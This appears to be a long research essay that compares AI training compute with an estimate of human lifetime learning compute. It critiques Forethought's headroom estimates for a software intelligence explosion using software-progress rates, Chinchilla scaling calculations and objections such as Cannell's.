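| With all of Epoch's figures | 10.7× | 12 |

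Correcting only the estimate of software progress removes nine of the ten extra years. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's updated version of the model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

Alexander also found that the choice of anchors made little difference to the forecast date. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the date barely changes with only the anchor for a brain-sized neural network with a horizon of hours to days. (He gives the evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP, but the figure in Cotra's report is 1e41.) This supports her average, which lies around 1e34 to 1e36 FLOP. It does not support 1e24 FLOP as the compute needed to train human-level AI, because removing the lifetime anchor would barely change the result.

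The correction to software progress does matter for the lifetime total as a long-run target. Under the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that the compute requirement would halve only every three and a half years and could fall by no more than about two OOMs, from 1e28 FLOP in 2020 to 1e26 by 2100. Her forecast therefore had AI training needing at least 100 times as much compute as human learning for the rest of the century. At 3.0× a year, software progress would achieve that whole two-OOM reduction in a little over four years.

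## How far is AI training from the human figure?

Forethought has published two estimates of the gap between AI training and human learning. Both compare an assumed training run for a future AI system with a human figure of 1e24 FLOP.

| Published | System | Assumed training compute (FLOP) | Gap to human learning (OOMs) | Total headroom (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-6 | 1e29 | 5 | 9 to 17, midpoint 13 |
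| August 2025 | ASARA | 1e28 | 4, widened to 2 to 6 | 6 to 16 |

The February 2025 Forethought note by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill got its figure of 1e29 by assuming that training compute would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The rest of its 13 OOMs is an estimate of possible gains beyond human learning. In Forethought's August paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden chose 1e28 for ASARA, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest AI developer could manage by the end of the decade. They called the result a "very toy calculation". Both publications use the same human figure, so the one-OOM difference between the two gaps comes entirely from the assumed training runs.

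Davidson and Houlden widened their estimate of 4 OOMs to a range of 2 to 6 because they were unsure about both ASARA's training compute and the brain's computation, but they attached no probability to the range. Uncertainty about the brain alone produces a range about this wide. If ASARA takes exactly 1e28 FLOP, the illustrative 90% interval for the lifetime budget worked out earlier, 3e21 to 4.3e25 FLOP, gives a gap of 2.4 to 6.5 OOMs. If ASARA's training compute is also uncertain by one OOM in each direction, independently of the brain's computation, the interval grows only to about 2.1 to 6.7. Neither interval is Forethought's. Both suggest that 2 to 6 is a reasonable range, though its upper end is slightly low.

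### Is a FLOP worth the same in a brain and in a chip?

To meet the condition that the AI system and the person are equally capable, Forethought assumes that each FLOP is, on average, as useful for AI research in ASARA as in a human expert's brain. It credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the argument for the 4-OOM gap.

A footnote in the August paper defends the assumption with a short calculation. Suppose an AI company runs ASARA on as much compute as it used for training, 1e21 FLOP/s, and that a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s:

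1e21 ÷ 1e15 = 1,000,000 human-equivalents

By definition, ASARA supplies 30 copies of each researcher at 30 times the speed, so a company with 1,000 researchers gets:

1,000 × 30 × 30 = 900,000 human-equivalents

The two results agree to within about 10%, but this isn't evidence that the FLOP are equally useful. The definition of ASARA sets the amount of labour, Forethought's guess about the chips sets the amount of compute, and one has to assume equal usefulness for the two to match.

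The guess about the chips is at least consistent with the assumed training run. At 1e21 FLOP/s, a run of 1e28 FLOP takes 1e7 seconds, or 116 days. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, gives three to four months as the usual outside estimate for the largest runs. The 1e29 FLOP run in the February note would take the same chips more than three years, so a company would need roughly ten times the compute to finish it in a similar time.

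The calculation also ties the assumption to one rate for the brain. A rate of 1e14 FLOP/s would widen the gap to 5 OOMs. But if ASARA's FLOP were as useful as the brain's, the same chips would then supply 10 million human-equivalents, about 11 times as many as the definition of ASARA allows. Keeping the definition would require assuming that each of ASARA's FLOP is only about a tenth as useful as the brain's. The system would then need more compute than a person to run as well as to learn, and the 5-OOM gap would cover only the difference in learning.

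The compute needed to run a model matters here because developers can trade it against training compute. A company can get better answers from a weaker model by letting it compute for longer, so the model needs less training than it would if it had to answer at the brain's rate. Developers also commonly make the opposite trade. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers "overtrain" frontier models by up to 100 times, relative to the mix of model size and data that performs best for a given amount of training compute. They do this to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run. Some of the 1e28 FLOP might therefore be used to save compute later, but a comparison of training totals would count it as inefficient learning.

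The February note says a GPT-6 computation might be more or less useful than a human one, and assumes they are equally useful as a rough estimate. That seems fair for a first pass, but it means the 4-OOM gap applies to a system that Forethought defined and nobody has trained.

### When is an AI system as capable as a person?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) proposes a milestone, testable in principle, called "AI-human parity". A company reaches it when it would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, who may use no AI developed after 2020. Davidson, the author, expects AI at that point to be far ahead of people in numbers, speed and knowledge, but well behind in sample efficiency (it would need much more data than a person to learn a new skill) and in applying what it has learned to new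 situations.

Parity in this sense is a fact about the output of two workforces. A million fast, well-read systems might equal a thousand researchers although no single system could do one researcher's job. It is then unclear which human total belongs in the formula. One AI system may also hold the specialist knowledge of all 1,000 researchers, whereas 1e24 FLOP pays for the education of one. Suppose that a single human-like learner went through one ordinary upbringing and then spent 5,000 hours on each of 1,000 specialities, at 1.8e22 FLOP apiece:

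1e24 + (1,000 × 1.8e22) = 1.9e25 FLOP

Compared with that total, a 1e28 training run is 2.7 OOMs less efficient, rather than 4. The thousand specialities are hypothetical, and real ones overlap a great deal, but breadth of knowledge could plausibly explain part of the gap.

Weak sample efficiency, by contrast, is a reason to think AI needs more training compute to match human researchers. Davidson argues that AI will match them by training on the millions of posts and billions of lines of code that people have written about current methods. When AI invents a replacement for those methods, no such material will exist for it. Davidson calls the extra work this creates a "paradigm tax", and thinks AI might fall back below parity until its developers have done that work, for instance by generating millions of worked examples of the new technique. A human researcher can often learn a new method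 from a few papers. If the test of equal capability included that skill, an AI system at parity would fail it, and developers would need more than 1e28 FLOP to train one that passed.

Current language models are better at learning from their context, the text they are given while running, than at learning from scratch in training. Davidson expects in-context learning to be one way AI catches up with people. It also complicates the comparison, because a person's 1e24 FLOP covers both kinds of learning, while a model's training compute excludes the compute it uses to learn in context.

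*AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligent AI, gives a more exact number. In its entry for October 2027, AI researchers narrow the gap to an agent "only around 4,000x less compute-efficient than the human brain". That is 3.6 OOMs, close to Forethought's 4. If the factor refers to training, and a human lifetime takes 1e24 FLOP, training the agent took the equivalent of 4e27 FLOP, though the scenario does not give this figure.

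One of the scenario's authors told a reader who took the line to be about data that they had first meant to write "data-efficiency", but had trouble settling on a definition and changed the word to compute. The author added that in the scenario, AI is about as data-efficient at the start of 2027 as in 2025, and overtakes people by the end of 2027. Data efficiency and compute efficiency can differ a lot, because training compute also depends on the computation spent on each piece of data.

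The data gap between AI and humans is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as a data point. Patel and Han speak of hundreds of trillions of tokens of pretraining data. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra estimated that 300 billion tokens are 100 lifetimes of reading. At that rate, even 100 trillion tokens are over 30,000 lifetimes, a gap of about 4.5 OOMs. Counting one data point per second of life instead makes it 5 OOMs. But a second of sight and sound carries far more information than a token, so a forecaster who counted raw sensory input would find a smaller gap, or possibly none. Compute can at least be expressed in the same unit for both, although the human figure is itself an estimate.

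### How large are training runs now?

OpenAI has released models under the GPT-6 name since Forethought wrote its note, but the name is a poor guide to training compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 on, with a large jump by GPT-6.2 and a further jump in a model that OpenAI has kept internal. A rule that gives each generation a fixed multiple of its predecessor's compute would have predicted steadier improvement.

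An extrapolation gives a rough idea of current sizes. Google announced Gemini Ultra, with its 5e25 FLOP of training, in December 2023. At the two growth rates already mentioned, 3.6× and 5× a year, the largest run three years later would be:

5e25 × 3.6³ ≈ 2.3e27 FLOP

5e25 × 5³ ≈ 6.3e27 FLOP

These totals are 3.4 and 3.8 orders of magnitude above the human figure. At the same rates, the largest run would pass 1e28 FLOP between spring 2027 and early 2028, and 1e29 between 2028 and late 2029.

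Both results may be too high. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and gw says that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Still, a training run of 1e28 FLOP now looks near-term, and one of 1e29 FLOP is probably a couple of years off.

The gap for today's models isn't yet an estimate of headroom, because they can't do all the work of human AI researchers, though they may be close. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI labour had already made progress about twice as fast, and that full automation was closer than he had thought. The less compute AI needs to reach the human level, the less room the human comparison leaves for improvement afterwards. If ASARA arrives after a training run of 3e27 FLOP instead of 1e28, for example, the gap to human learning is 3.5 OOMs instead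 of 4.

### How many years of software progress is that?

Epoch AI's 2026 review of software progress collected estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls. Its own best guess, including all stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. An older estimate that covers only pretraining is 3×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. At the low end is 2.23× a year, from an experimental study led by Hans Gundlach. The table converts these rates into years (the conversions are not Epoch AI's):

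| Software progress per year | Basis | Years for 4 OOMs | Years for 5 OOMs | Years for 13 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 13 | 17 | 43 |
| 2.23× | Gundlach's experiments | 11 | 14 | 37 |
| 3× | Earlier pretraining estimate | 8 | 10 | 27 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 2.4 | 2.9 | 8 |

Each conversion divides the number of OOMs by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor. The result is how many years the improvement would take at the past rate. It isn't a forecast, because ASARA might change that rate.

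Forethought itself equates one OOM with one year of progress, but its years include growth in hardware. It reasons that effective compute has risen about 10× a year, with chips and software each contributing half of the progress (in OOMs). On that assumption, 4 OOMs is four years of overall AI progress, or eight years of software progress. If Epoch AI is right that software alone contributes 10× a year, and physical compute grows 5× a year on top of that, effective compute grows 50× a year and 13 OOMs is under eight years of overall progress. A headline such as "13 years of progress" can therefore refer to very different amounts of improvement.

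The rates rest on weak evidence. Researchers usually have to guess the training compute of the models they study, and benchmarks go out of date before they can show a long trend. One method finds models that reach the same score with less compute and fits a line through what is often a handful of points, which has produced results as absurd as 30,000× a year. Another fits a statistical model that treats all developers' software as equally good at any given date. A critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review and had co-written the study Whitfill criticized, called that "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho also found his own best guess hard to reconcile with the models' designs. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is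 almost six years older, but their designs don't look that different.

In Gundlach's experiments, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than the older LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3e16. A simple extrapolation to 1e23 gives a factor of over 20,000. A single invention therefore yields larger gains as training runs grow, and researchers who compare models from different years may count those gains as new software progress. The 20,000 figure is unreliable because the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, but it is plausible that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

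This matters for the conversion because a software intelligence explosion would happen with hardware fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the distortion is small if companies measure progress from one year's models to the next. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3e25 FLOP, and the previous year's algorithms would have needed 1e26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3×. If the company instead tests the new algorithms at the previous year's scale of 1e25 FLOP, the old ones need 2.5e25 to match them, a gain of 2.5×. Four OOMs would take about 7.6 years at 3.3× a year and about 10 years at 2.5×. Davidson asks companies to publish both numbers, which would show how big the correction is.

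### Did software progress speed up in 2026?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards (Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

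It would be tempting to multiply the yearly OOMs of software progress by seven. At 3× a year, or 0.48 OOM, that would give 3.4 OOMs a year, and AI training would catch up with human learning in 14 months. But loss doesn't convert into effective compute so simply. Standard scaling laws have the form

loss = floor + A × (effective compute)^(−α)

where the floor, A and α depend on the data. As loss approaches the floor, each further OOM of effective compute lowers it by less. If this law holds, a sevenfold faster fall in loss needs more than a sevenfold increase in the growth of effective compute.

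However, effective compute includes physical compute, and gw argues that much of the change came from physical compute. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and then scaled up with compute it already had. Averaging the fitted slopes from early 2024 to November 2026 gives a fall of about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate (this average is not gw's). The data don't show how much of the change came from the accumulated research, which is delayed software progress, and how much came from the larger training runs.

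Measures of what models can do also show no matching jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, summarises a later METR note on this mismatch. METR now estimates the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, depending on the fit, but two indices that combine many capability tests show no break at that point. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, and that this can raise test scores while loss hardly changes.

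Other evidence also shows that loss misses a large part of the progress that a comparison with a 30-year-old researcher has to include. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among openly available reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier. The rates based on capability are therefore better for converting 4 or 5 OOMs into years, despite their wide error bars.

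### How much of the progress is better data?

Patel and Han tested this by training small models on combinations of old and new methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on different pairings of recipe and text, using up to 1e19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44×, or 1.9× a year. Data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain, measured in OOMs. Better models alone improved efficiency by only 24% a year, and at that pace 4 OOMs would take over 40 years. The yearly rates are not Patel and Han's.

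Byrnes arrived at a similar figure for algorithms in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guessed that, apart from the Transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm had made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggested that this 600-fold saving might combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from data. The overall saving is well documented, but the breakdown is his guess.

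Patel and Han warn against extending their result to the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so they gain more from carefully chosen text than large models, which can still learn from poorer material. Patel and Han also think new model designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, a benefit that a test at a fixed 1e19 FLOP can't detect.

Some gains from data arise partly because the compute used to produce the data isn't counted. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The figure of 1e24 FLOP for a human student similarly excludes the computation done by the brains of the people who wrote the textbooks.

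If AI's training efficiency comes mostly from its data, its learning algorithms may be further behind the brain than 4 OOMs suggests. A developer who trains ASARA on expertly selected material gives it an advantage over a person, who learns from ordinary experience. If that material cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, the same algorithm would have needed 1e29 FLOP to learn from ordinary human experience, and the gap in learning ability would be 5 OOMs. Total headroom wouldn't change, because the developer would already have used one OOM of the possible gains from better data.

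Gains from better data may also be harder to repeat. So far, developers have mostly filtered existing text or paid experts to produce more. Davidson expects improvement to get harder once the data are as good as the best people can make them. After that, AI would have to construct better examples itself, using compute that is also needed for other research. He thinks this and the paradigm tax would probably at most double the time a software intelligence explosion takes.

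## How far beyond human learning could software improve?

An AI system that learned as efficiently as a person would still have room to improve. In February 2025, Forethought put the limit of training efficiency 4 to 12 OOMs beyond human learning. Davidson and Houlden estimated 4 to 10 in their August paper for Forethought. Matching human learning accounts for another 2 to 6 OOMs, so the midpoints give 4 OOMs up to the human level and 7 beyond it. Most of the headroom therefore comes from a list of ways a learner might do better than a brain, and hardly depends on the 1e24 FLOP figure.

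### Seven possible gains

| Possible gain over human learning | Range | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data, since the brain sees little for its size | 10 to 100,000× | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
| Higher data quality | 3 to 300× | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100× | 0.5 to 2 |
| Extending the variation between people | 3 to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
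| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30× | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven multiplied | 7,300 to 9e13× | 3.9 to 14 |

The first three gains concern what a person learns from. The gain from relevance comes from avoiding the idle time discussed earlier. Better quality would be a separate gain, because even a focused student learns mostly from mediocre explanations. AI could write much better ones and add demonstrations of work that no human can do.

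The other four concern the brain itself. Its signals travel slowly through three-dimensional tissue, it can't reuse one set of weights in several places as a Transformer does, and each synapse changes only in response to what happens nearby. AI software doesn't have these constraints, though chips have their own, especially in moving data to and from memory. Evolution also developed the brain's hardware and software together, but nobody can do that for AI while the hardware stays fixed.

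To account for the variation between people, Forethought imagines combining all the best mutations and then making more changes of the same kind, which would add over 100 IQ points. It roughly calculates that doubling the computation in a human lifetime is equivalent to gaining about 30 points, so 100 points is equivalent to a little over three doublings, or a factor of 10.

Algorithms better than human learning are possible because evolution searches blindly and gets stuck with bad designs. For example, one nerve in the giraffe runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started. AI could also write a learning algorithm far longer than the genome, or put knowledge into a system directly instead of having the system learn it.

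Coordination fits the list least well. Copies of an AI system could exchange internal activations, whereas people have to talk, but this would mainly help the copies do more together with what they have already learned. It is less clear that it would reduce the compute needed to train any of them.

### Why the range stops at 10

Multiplying the highest values gives 14 OOMs, but Forethought uses 10, because 14 seems extremely high and because some gains may appear under more than one heading. For example, if clever people are clever because they have slightly better learning algorithms, then "variation between people" and "better learning algorithms" are partly the same improvement, and replacing a poor textbook with a good one improves both relevance and quality.

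The figure of 10 OOMs is a judgement. An earlier version of the paper gave the product of the highest values as 12 OOMs, but a reader added them up and got 14. The authors corrected the total and kept the 10, so the allowance for double counting rose from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new reason.

Correcting for double counting should also lower the bottom of the range, which they left at 4. For instance, merging the gains from variation and algorithms would lower it by half an order of magnitude.

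There is another reason to narrow the range, and it works on both ends. As with the lifetime budget, the inputs are unlikely to be all at their highest or all at their lowest. If each range is a 90% interval, symmetric on a log scale, and the gains are independent, the widths combine to:

√(4² + 0.52² + 2² + 1.52² + 0.52² + 1² + 0.52²) ≈ 4.9 OOMs

This calculation, which is not Forethought's, gives a range of about 6.5 to 11.4 OOMs, centred on 8.9. Both ends are higher than those of Forethought's range of 4 to 10. Forethought's range would be right if the overlaps remove about 2 OOMs from the centre, which is possible but hard to check. Two thirds of the variance comes from the gain from more data, so that gain deserves a closer look.

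### The brain as an undertrained language model

Forethought assumes that the brain has about 1e14 parameters, counting each synapse as one, and processes 1e9 data points, or one for every 100,000 parameters. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that language models make the best use of training compute with around 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it processes.

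The Chinchilla paper also fitted a formula for a language model's loss, which makes it possible to put a number on the waste. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered more precise values of its constants than the paper itself prints:

loss = 1.6934 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.6934 is the floor that no amount of training removes. With the brain's figures, the other two terms are:

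size term = 406.4 / (1e14)^0.3392 ≈ 0.007

data term = 410.7 / (1e9)^0.2849 ≈ 1.121

The loss is about 2.82. Nearly all of the excess over the floor comes from the lack of data, so making the model even bigger would barely reduce the loss.

The next step is to find the cheapest model with the same loss. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so we want the smallest N × D for which the two terms still add up to 1.128. At that point, a 1% increase in size lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data, which requires:

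0.3392 × size term = 0.2849 × data term

The size term is then 0.515 and the data term 0.613. Solving for N and D:

N = (406.4 / 0.515)^(1/0.3392) ≈ 3.5e8 parameters

D = (410.7 / 0.613)^(1/0.2849) ≈ 8.3e9 tokens

training compute = 6 × 3.5e8 × 8.3e9 ≈ 1.7e19 FLOP

The same rule gives 6 × 1e14 × 1e9 = 6e23 FLOP for the brain-sized model, which is close to the usual estimate of 1e24. Dividing 6e23 by 1.7e19 gives about 35,000, or 4.5 OOMs. This is the figure in Forethought's appendix, where Davidson and Houlden credit Tamay Besiroglu with the code.

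The result isn't sensitive to the constants. With the Chinchilla paper's rounded exponents, the model that needs the least compute has about 2.5e8 parameters and takes 1.3e19 FLOP, a saving of 4.7 OOMs. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula after finding that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and their constants also give 4.7 OOMs.

### Would so small a model match a brain?

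Taken literally, the calculation equates a human mind with a language model of 350 million parameters. That size is within the range used to fit the Chinchilla formula, which started at 70 million parameters. Developers have trained many models of about that size, and they can produce readable sentences but can't do a researcher's job.

The calculation compares two language models. The formula predicts that a network with 1e14 parameters trained on only a billion tokens would perform about as poorly as the small one. People learn with roughly the same numbers but perform well, so the brain must learn far more from each data point than the formula predicts.

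Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He argues that brain size can't account for human data efficiency, as some people propose. Larger models do need less data, but in the Chinchilla formula even an infinitely large model needs about a tenth as much as a compute-optimal one with the same loss. In the calculation above, the brain-sized model has nearly 300,000 times as many parameters as the small one and still needs an eighth as much data. Patel estimates that humans are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than models, and infers that they are on a different scaling curve.

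If he is right, we can't use the curve for language models to estimate how much a brain would gain from more data. The brain might keep improving through thousands of years of experience, or it might have learned most of what matters by age 30. Forethought concedes that the brain may scale completely differently, which is why its range for this gain starts at 1 OOM. But the top of that range, 5 OOMs, makes sense only if the brain behaves roughly like a language model.

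Even for language models, the calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The largest model used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters, roughly 6,000 times fewer than the 1e14 in the calculation. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five models with the fewest tokens per parameter because the formula described them badly. Those models had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, compared with 0.00001 for the brain.

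In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found a related fault. The formula adds a size term to a data term, which assumes that the two don't interact, and in their tests its errors grew where size and data were most out of balance. They fix this by raising the sum to a power. That change alone would not affect the 4.5 OOMs, because two models with equal loss have equal sums whatever the power. The refitted constants might change the figure, but none of their runs comes anywhere near the brain's ratio of size to data.

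### What counts as one data point?

The assumption of one data point per second matters more than any of these technical problems. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, or tens to hundreds of billions of tokens if one includes the senses. The table keeps the brain at 1e14 parameters and repeats the calculation for different amounts of data:

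| Data points in 30 years | Per second | Cheapest equal-loss model (FLOP) | Saving if the brain's total stays at 1e24 (OOMs) | Saving if the brain's total rises with data (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e8 (language only) | 0.2 | 9e17 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 1e9 | 1 | 1.7e19 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 1e10 | 10 | 1.2e21 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 1e11 | 100 | 7e22 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 1e12 | 1,000 | 4.5e24 | −0.7 | 2.1 |

Only the 4.5 is a published figure. The fourth column treats the 1e24 FLOP as fixed, since the brain does the same work however we divide its experience into data points. At 100 data points per second, the saving shrinks to about 1 OOM, and at 1,000 the brain would be more efficient than the best language model. The last column applies the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token to the brain too. This keeps the saving larger, but at 100 data points per second it implies the brain runs at 6e16 FLOP/s, 60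 times the usual estimate.

Patel argues for the low counts on the grounds that people born blind or deaf miss much of the sensory stream and are just as intelligent, so most of it can't be essential. But that only shows that a person can do without one sense when the others remain. The choice of count can change the largest of the seven gains by several orders of magnitude.

### More capability or less compute?

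Developers can use a gain in training efficiency to get a more capable system from the same compute, or to reach the same capability with less compute. Forethought calls the limits on these gains "upwards" and "downwards", and its 4 to 10 OOMs are upward limits. Ten OOMs upwards means that a training run of 1e24 FLOP would produce a system as capable as one that took 1e34 FLOP at the efficiency of human learning.

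The same number is absurd as a reduction in the compute needed to train a human-level AI. Ten OOMs below 1e24 is 1e14 FLOP, which a single V100 chip can perform in a second. Spread over a billion data points, that is 100,000 FLOP for each, enough to train a network of about 17,000 parameters. These figures are not Forethought's. Its own example is that no one could train a human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses for one pass through its network. A system that does a researcher's job needs a certain amount of knowledge, and learning it takes some minimum amount of computation. Capability has no equally obvious maximum, so there may be much more room to improve capability than to reduce training compute.

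Early childhood may be such a minimum. In a discussion of the February estimate, one reader argued that evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years, when a child builds a model of the world. If even one year out of 30 can't be shortened, better teaching could reduce the total by at most a factor of 30, or 1.5 OOMs. The top values for relevance and quality multiply to 3,000, which is far above that limit. They are more plausible if better material produces a more capable adult than if it must produce the same adult sooner.

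The Chinchilla calculation holds the loss fixed and reduces the compute. We can instead keep the compute at 6e23 FLOP and reduce the loss by dividing that compute optimally between parameters and data. Under the formula, this gives a model with about 41 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, with a loss of 1.92 instead of 2.82. The gain is again 4.5 OOMs, because the formula has no minimum size below which a model can't learn a skill. At one data point per second, a person would need about 77,000 years to get through that much data.

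The claim that upward gains from better software would be equivalent to training with 1e34 FLOP can't be checked directly, because nobody can train a system with that much compute to see what it can do. The claim also assumes that capability keeps rising with effective compute far beyond anything developers have tried.

### How much are the ranges worth?

The ranges came largely from interviews. One critic asked why better learning algorithms should be worth 3 to 30× and not 300× or 3 million×, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. One of the paper's authors agreed that this item was "especially ungrounded". The item was in effect a catch-all for all remaining improvements, added because a reviewer had pointed out that omitting them would bias the estimate downwards.

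He defended the list as a whole on the grounds that some of its numbers can be traced to a source, such as the Chinchilla calculation and the hours of focused study. The interviews also turned up several large improvements beyond the brain, when they could have turned up none. These are fair reasons to think software has some room to improve beyond the brain, but they do little to show whether that room is 4, 10 or 20 orders of magnitude. Forethought says the gains from escaping physical constraints and from better algorithms could plausibly exceed its upper values.

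A more empirical objection is that gains this large would far exceed anything researchers have measured. Forethought raises this objection to its own estimate. It notes that Epoch AI found a 2-OOM (100×) improvement in training efficiency over three years for models at the level of GPT-2, and didn't find a much bigger gain over any period. Epoch AI's later best guess of 10× a year would imply more, but that estimate is very uncertain.

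The objection is weaker than it looks, because those measurements track how far the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen, and limits should be tightest in that direction. One could measure the upward gain, in which compute is fixed and capability rises, by training the best possible model with GPT-2's compute and working out how much compute 2019 methods would have needed to match it. The authors knew of no such data. Gundlach's finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale suggests that upward gains are larger.

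Other technologies have improved this much. A reader of the paper pointed out that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. The author replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the question here is how far software can improve after matching the brain.

### Is the brain already near the best possible design?

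The engineer Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that sudden software gains of many orders of magnitude are unlikely. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had written that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum, and that its software is probably not even 1% efficient. Cannell answers that being far from a theoretical limit doesn't make a design bad, and notes that cars are also far from the limits of aerodynamics. He thinks it is better to ask whether one property of a design could be improved without making another worse, and that brains come reasonably close to the point where none could.

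Energy use depends mostly on hardware, which forecasts of a software explosion hold fixed. On software, he argues that evolution has explored designs for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in distant lineages. AI researchers explored many of the same designs and also arrived at neural networks. If a radically better method existed, one of these searches would probably have found it. He adds that programmers have usually needed only a few years to get the most out of each new games console, which suggests that people find the limits of software quickly once the hardware exists.

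A commenter objected that chimpanzee brains are the product of the same long search, so this argument would seem to rule out any animal surpassing chimpanzees by as much as humans have. Cannell's answer is that human brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer, and that the leap came from language and culture, which can happen only once. That explains the human case, but it also implies that a large gain in capability was available with almost no change to the learning algorithm. The two sides disagree about whether another such gain exists.

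He has a better argument against the gain from variation between people. Around 100 billion humans have lived, and he sees no sign that any of them was ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. If the best combination of human genes would produce someone far abler, he would expect a few people to have come partway there. His explanation, that the cleverest people are those with the fewest harmful mutations, is more doubtful. Another commenter said that genetic studies had ruled it out as the main cause, and that intelligence resembles height, which depends on many common variants with small effects. In that case, no one has ever had more than a fraction of the favourable variants, and the absence of anyone far abler than von Neumann is only weak evidence against a large gain.

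Cannell's argument also doesn't apply to the gains from data. Even if evolution had found the best possible learning algorithm, it would have had no way to give an animal 77,000 years of schooling. If we accept the argument completely and remove all four gains that concern the brain itself, the three that concern data still multiply to between 90 and 3e8, or 2 to 8.5 OOMs. The top of that range again relies on treating the brain as an undertrained language model. If we reduce that gain to its minimum of 10, the range becomes 2 to 4.5 OOMs.

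Cannell writes that he has found potential for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there", but he thinks developers will need much of it just to reach powerful AI. This is a problem for Forethought's sum even if the brain is far from optimal, because developers can't gain again from tricks on the list that they already used to build ASARA.

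## How does the spread change forecasts of a software intelligence explosion?

A lower human figure makes a very large software intelligence explosion more likely but has much less effect on the chance of a moderate one. The human figure affects the forecast mainly through the headroom, and a moderate explosion can happen well before software gets near its limits. Davidson and Houlden's August 2025 simulation for Forethought, which has headroom as one of its four inputs, lets us work out the size of the effect.

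### How the simulation works

The simulation starts when a company puts ASARA to work, and it holds the company's compute fixed from then on. It moves forward one doubling of software at a time, and calculates how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

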